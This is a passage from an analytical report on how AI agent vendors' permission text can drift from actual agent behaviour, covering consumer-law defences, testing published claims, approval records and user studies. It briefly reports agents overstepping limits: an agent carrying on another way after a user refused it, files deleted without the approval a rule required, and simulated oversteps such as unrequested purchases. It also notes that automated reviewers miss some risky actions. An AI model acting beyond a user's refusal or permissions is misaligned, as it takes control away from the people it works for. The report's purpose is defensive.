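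An approval claim could still come under SB 53 if the developer used it to describe how it manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a large developer wrote in its safety framework that its most capable agents can't change their own training code unless an engineer approves each change. If the approval step didn't work and the developer knew it, that sentence could be a false statement about how it manages that risk. The same document might also contain a claim about email permissions that SB 53 doesn't cover.

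New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly restricts false statements by large frontier developers about how they handle severe risks. For ordinary permission claims, general consumer law will matter far more than either statute.

### "The user chose the setting"

A vendor accused of misdescribing an agent is likely to argue first that the user agreed to what happened. This is a good defence if the text the user saw covered the action. For example, a user who selects "send emails without asking" can't complain that the agent sent an email without asking.

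The defence is much weaker if the vendor has to combine several texts to show that the user consented. In *Rodriguez*, the consent depended on an inference from one phrase and a link in a pop-up window. The FTC called Facebook's "Only Friends" misleading even though users could have found the setting for friends' apps. Muse's "Allow Always" falls somewhere between these cases, because the user approved messages to buyers and the dispute is whether that approval included closing a sale.

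Apple had started asking iPhone users whether an app could track them, and Google also argued that their answers were relevant to consent. Seeborg didn't accept that allowing an app to track gave Google permission, since those users had still switched off Google's own setting. If an agent uses a connector to send an email after its user has blocked sending, the vendor could point to the broader permission on Google's consent screen, but on Seeborg's reasoning the user's more specific choice should prevail.

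### "The terms warned about errors"

Most vendors warn that their AI can make mistakes, which is true but usually too general to contradict a specific promise. A user who reads both "AI can make mistakes" and "Purchases need your approval every time" will probably conclude that the agent may pick the wrong brand of coffee but will ask before paying for it. The FTC's statement supports that reading. In a case about the mouthwash Listerine, the FTC held that a formal admission that the product offered no absolute prevention didn't correct the message that it prevented colds.

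A specific warning next to the promise gives a vendor a stronger defense. Anthropic, for example, warns that its automated check "can miss risky actions", which is the failure a user would complain about. A published error rate is more precise, but where it appears matters. OpenAI published Operator's confirmation rate in a system card that few shoppers would open, so the figure would carry more weight against a claim by a business that had studied the card before buying.

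Vendors might also call phrases such as "you stay in control" puffery, meaning boasts that nobody takes literally. The FTC generally doesn't pursue such boasts. But it based one of its charges against Facebook on the words "more control", because Facebook used them to introduce a change that took some control away. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use its terms to exclude or limit liability under the Product Liability Directive.

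### "The product changed after we wrote that"

Software changes constantly, so this defence is often true. Ryan Radia of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made it for Google in the Safari case. According to eWeek's *Google $22.5M Settlement With FTC Over Privacy Criticized by Industry Group*, he blamed the whole problem on a change by Apple that made one of Google's help pages inaccurate, and he saw no evidence of harm to users. The institute warned that the settlement would discourage innovation.

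This argument has some merit, since a company can't rewrite a page the same day another company changes its software without notice. But the FTC alleged that Google had exploited an exception in Safari, which is more than failing to update a page. Google settled, so no court decided which account was correct.

The FTC's three elements leave little room for the defence. A customer who reads an outdated help page is misled even if the page was accurate when the vendor published it. The page's history matters more to the remedy. If the vendor corrects the page within days of learning about the change, a regulator has little reason to act, and a court may see no need for an injunction.

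The defence is weakest when the vendor made the change itself, because it controlled both the product and the text and knew the release date before its customers did.

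## How vendors can keep the text accurate

Vendors can check their help pages against a new version of their product before customers get it. Software companies already run automatic tests after each change to their code to find what has stopped working. According to *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), documentation has no such safeguard, so people update it by hand and often incompletely. But a tester can check many written claims against the software in much the same way.

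A vendor can treat every sentence it publishes about permissions as a requirement and keep a list of these claims. Each entry gives the exact words, every page and screen where they appear, the name of the employee responsible for them, the tests that check them and the last product version that passed.

### Testing "deletion always needs approval"

Suppose a vendor wants to publish this sentence about an agent that can delete things in four ways: with a file tool, a shell command, an email connector or a browser. The employee responsible for the sentence first has to define deletion. Moving a file to the bin might not count, while overwriting it with a blank one probably should. The sentence then predicts a result for every state a session can be in:

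| Session state | Result if the sentence is true |
|---|---|
| New session, no saved choices | prompt |
| User approved one deletion earlier | prompt again |
| User chose "always allow" for deletions | prompt |
| User later withdrew "always allow" | prompt |
| User reopens an old session after withdrawing it | prompt |
| Automated reviewer is on | prompt |
| Nobody is there to answer | no deletion |

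The vendor can spot a problem in the third row without running a test. If the product has a working "always allow" button for deletions, the sentence is false for everyone who has pressed it. The vendor can remove the button or add "unless you choose 'always allow'" to the sentence.

The four tools and seven states make 84 cases across the web, desktop and phone versions. Outsiders have to wait for the model to attempt each deletion, but the vendor's engineers can pass a ready-made tool call to the harness and see whether a prompt appears. If ordinary code decides whether to show the prompt, one run per case is usually enough, and the whole set might take minutes.

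Testing takes longer if a model decides what counts as a deletion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools into categories such as "delete" and "send" based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation, rules that blocked a category missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. When Yan repeated the sorting ten times, five of ten difficult tools got different action labels from run to run. A vendor that relied on this kind of classifier couldn't truthfully say a rule "always" works. To rule out a failure rate above about 5%, the vendor would need 59 runs without a failure per case, or 4,956 in all.

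Suppose a test case fails because the desktop version deletes a file without asking in a reopened session. If the fault is new, the vendor can delay the release so that no customer encounters it. If customers already have the fault, delaying the next version protects nobody, so the vendor should correct the page that day and fix the product as soon as it can. If the behaviour is sensible and the page described it carelessly, correcting the page is enough.

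Anthropic has fixed a fault much like this one. Before version 2.1.27, according to a release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.27*, Claude Code would delete files without asking if a user had allowed all shell commands, even if the user had also added an ask rule for `rm`, the command that deletes files. The tests should also include ordinary but awkward inputs, such as folder names with parentheses. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code had been discarding file rules for such folders, which left some writable that should have been read-only. Anthropic fixed this too, and its permissions page now uses a folder called "Finance (2024)" as an example.

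Engineers should write tests from the published sentence, because those who work from the code tend to test what it already does. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automated this for ordinary program documentation. A language model wrote tests from the documentation alone, and the system ran them on the real code. To avoid false alarms, the model also wrote a fresh version of the code from the documentation, and the system reported a mismatch only if the real code failed a test that the fresh version passed. It found 13 previously unknown mismatches in open-source projects, and developers have since fixed ten. The method misses some mismatches by design, and it was applied to descriptions of single functions. Permission text is harder to test because the correct result also depends on settings and on what happened earlier in the session.

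Support questions can reveal claims that nobody thought to test. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a 43-day pilot at Amazon in which one program drafted an answer to each support ticket from the documentation alone. Another program compared the draft with the human engineer's answer and recorded any fact that the documentation lacked. The system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. A person has to approve every correction before publication. The pilot's service analysed experiments and had nothing to do with permissions. Support questions would also miss any permission gap that users don't notice.

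### Why text and product drift apart

Frequent releases are the most visible cause of inaccurate text. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) puts Claude Code at version 2.1.114 on 18 April 2026, and Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) puts it at 2.1.235 on 18 August. The version number rose by about one a day over those four months.

An accurate help page can become wrong within a week. On 3 November Anthropic added a check to Claude Code that asked users before a web or shell tool call sent their account email address over the network. On 9 November it limited the check to certain shell commands and made Claude Code refuse those without asking.

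A vendor could require programmers to list the published sentences affected by each change to permission code. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 29,669 code changes written by AI agents, treats any change without a documentation update as possible drift. This simpler signal will flag many changes that need no new text. Masoero's system included a more selective check, which looked up the pages that described the changed code, but it found no gaps during the pilot. Masoero notes that the check could only catch changes to code that somebody had already linked to a page. Building and maintaining those links would be a large part of the work.

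Behaviour can also change without any change to the permission code. On 9 November Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code and moved Pro and Max users who had chosen version 5.1 to the new one. A new model may attempt different actions or ask questions at different moments. The automated reviewer normally runs on Anthropic's servers, so the version number on a user's computer doesn't fully identify the reviewer. Vendors therefore need to repeat their tests when they change a model, and record the model alongside the product version.

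Several teams usually describe the same control, and each may shorten the rule differently. Designers probably write the labels, support staff the help pages, and marketing staff the launch posts. Names can also differ. Anthropic warns that Claude Code displays one tool as "Stop Task" but permission rules must call it `TaskStop`. Vendors can reduce these differences by keeping one master text and linking to it. For example, Anthropic's page for developers who build their own agents links to an explanation of how add-ons called mods affect permissions instead of repeating it, so Anthropic has one less passage to update.

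The hardest cause to remove is that different controls cover different tools. The University of Vermont tried to clarify this for its own staff and students with a table, shortened here:

| Control | What it governs | What enforces it | Can users override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Claude's tools for reading, editing and searching files; also decide whether any other tool may run | Claude Code | not a refusal set by the organisation |
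| Sandbox file rules | shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's file-reading tool | the operating system | yes, users can widen access |

This table is good because it lets readers see at a glance that neither control covers everything, but it has its own problems. The university calls an organisation's deny rule "absolute", meaning that users can't cancel it, but a reader could easily think the rule stops every way of reading a file. Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply such rules to its search tools. The table also has no row for mods. Since 9 November, tool calls that a mod makes itself raise no prompt, even under the user's own ask rules. The university last updated its page on 31 August, so the page doesn't mention this change. A customer's explanation can go out of date just as the vendor's can, and the customer doesn't know what the next release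 will change.

### How users read permission requests

A sentence can pass every test and still mislead users, so vendors also need to know how they interpret it. Three studies from the second half of 2026 help with this, although none compared different wordings of the same permission.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. About a third looked mainly at which file the request named, and a quarter at the command or title. Vendors therefore can't count on users reading a qualification at the end of a prompt.

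One interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that "deny" can mean either "don't take this particular action" or "don't pursue this approach at all". The effect of "No" in Claude Code also varies. According to Anthropic, Claude continues working if the user types a comment with the refusal, but stops if the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation. Two buttons, "No, try another way" and "No, stop", would make the difference visible.

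The researchers recruited many of the volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and the participants reported their own habits. People tend to overstate how carefully they read, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7%.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%).

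This was a single survey, and it doesn't show that warnings make people careless. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but other differences between the groups may explain the result. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is also reasonable. Still, vendors shouldn't assume that expert users will make up for an unclear prompt.

Yan's August experiment is the only one of the three that observed decisions. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only ten, because a model had already let eight harmless ones through. Participants in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"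 or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

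People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest oversteps, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. The difference from the group that approved everything is statistically significant, but the difference from automated review is not after Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The experiment has limits. Nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the first 94 participants gave a similar result. The model had passed all seven oversteps to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show how people do when a reviewer misses some, as Anthropic's reviewer does. Yan can't explain why the rule writers approved more. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already made the important decision.

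"Ask" can be an accurate label for a setting that protects people less than they expect. Yan makes the sensible but untested suggestion that vendors show users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it.

A vendor can measure how people understand a label by showing it to people who have never used the product, describing an action and asking what the agent will do. The vendor then compares their predictions with the expected results in its tests. Yan collected 121 complete responses in two days and paid $10 for each, so a study of that size costs about $1,200, plus fees and staff time. If a fifth of participants wrongly expect a prompt, the label needs rewriting even if every word is true. A fifth may well count as the "significant minority" that concerns the FTC.

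### Practices and their costs

The label on a setting should state when a model decides in the user's place. Michael and Roesner argue that any permission system must be open about when and how it uses language models, and Codex's separate reviewer setting shows that a menu can include this information. The disclosure should also cover what happens when the reviewer fails. On 3 November Anthropic added a notice that appears when auto mode's check gives no answer about a tool call by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. Previously the main screen showed nothing in such cases. Disclosing the model's role may put some customers off, which gives vendors a commercial reason to leave it out.

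A standing permission should show what it covers and when it ends. A button could do this with a label such as "Always allow `npm test` in this project". Anthropic publishes a table of how long each kind of approval lasts in Claude Code, and Meta's wording for Muse lets users choose how long a permission lasts. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything the approval would allow, so users get more one-off prompts for complicated commands.

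Testers can check revocation only if the vendor states when it takes effect. "You can withdraw access at any time" covers when users can act, but not when the agent loses access. Anthropic states that if a user removes a rule in Claude Code while Claude is working, the change applies from Claude's next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the change did not apply until Claude finished its turn. A tester can check this in one session. The harder task for the vendor is finding every copy of a permission, including any that survive in old sessions, as Michael and Roesner found in Cowork.

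Approval records should contain both what the user saw and what ran. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala proposes recording what the user saw and letting the approval cover only that. A commentary in Infosecurity Magazine adds the policy version and the information behind the decision. A useful record would therefore hold:

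- the full text of the prompt and the user's answer
- the rule, person or model that made the decision
- the tool call that actually ran, and its result
- the time, product version and model

Such a record would have shortened the argument about what Matt Robb agreed to when he chose "Allow Always" for Muse. But it helps only if the user could read the prompt. On 30 October, Anthropic changed one of Claude Code's screens so that users can't approve a blocked call when part of it is hidden, for example because the window is too small.

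More developers want records of what agents do than keep them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% asked for lasting information or audit logs, while only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agent actions. One obstacle is the amount there is to read: 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The default view should therefore show deletions, payments and messages first, with the rest one click away. Records also raise privacy concerns. A full record of an email agent contains other people's messages, so vendors need to limit who can read it and how long they keep it.

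Dating each change to a help page takes very little work. Anthropic already notes in many places how earlier versions of Claude Code behaved, and it publishes dated release notes. Outsiders can use the release notes. Ishikawa, for example, tested the changed behaviour of Shift+Tab in approval prompts and published the result the day after the release.

When a past description was wrong, the vendor should tell the people who relied on it. If the vendor only fixes the rule for folders with parentheses, users still won't know whether an agent had already changed files in a folder they thought was read-only. A notice might read: "From 3 to 19 November, our help page said the assistant asks before deleting files, but it did not ask in tasks you reopened. You reopened two tasks in that period, and the assistant deleted the files listed below." The vendor can write the last sentence only if it kept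 records of which tasks were reopened and which files were deleted.

Correction notices are the least comfortable practice on this list for vendors, since a customer could use one in court. But correcting the page quietly may not protect a vendor much, because Google still owed damages for the years when its old text was up. Users would learn to ignore notices if they received too many. A reasonable rule is to contact users when the agent had more freedom than the text described, and to use the release notes for cases where it asked for permission unnecessarily.

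### Is precise text too long to read?

Vendors can object that precise text is unreadable and soon goes out of date. Claude Code's permissions page supports the first objection, because few people will finish reading it. Salerno and colleagues also warn that giving users more information doesn't always make oversight easier.

Precise text can be short. "Asks before deleting, unless you choose 'always allow'" has eight words and is true in more cases than "deletion always needs approval". The vendor can put a sentence like that on the button, a table of settings and their results one click away, and the full rules on a reference page for administrators. Each level can leave out details, as long as what it says is true on its own. Notes about old versions can move to a linked history.

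The objection is stronger for products whose rules are complicated. If nobody can describe a setting accurately in a short sentence, the vendor should consider simplifying it. Simplifying has a drawback too, since some of Claude Code's exceptions exist because customers need them.

Vague text goes out of date more slowly only because it commits the vendor to less. A vendor can generate the table of settings and results from its latest tests, so that a change in behaviour either updates the table or stops the release. People would still have to write the labels and explanations, and check them when the table changes.

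### Which practices have evidence

Most of these practices are proposals, and even the better-supported ones haven't been tried on permission text.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Writing tests from published sentences | Kiecker and colleagues found real mismatches, but in ordinary program documentation |
| Finding gaps through support questions | one pilot; in 25 of 35 cases, judges preferred the answer the system gave after a correction to its earlier one |
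| Keeping approval records | two surveys show demand and low use; neither tested whether records improve decisions |
| Previewing what an action will change | developers who inspect code changes line by line report approving some risky actions unread less often, which may not be cause and effect |
| Saying when a model decides | hands-on tests show the problem; nobody has tested the remedy on users |
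| Showing scope and duration | some products do it; none of the three user studies compared versions |
| Testable revocation, dated changes, correction notices | proposals, with some examples in Anthropic's documentation |

Wu and colleagues suggest design ideas, including previews and ways to undo an agent's actions, for future studies to assess. Vendors could run many of those studies themselves by giving two groups of users different labels and counting how many in each group correctly predict what the agent will do.
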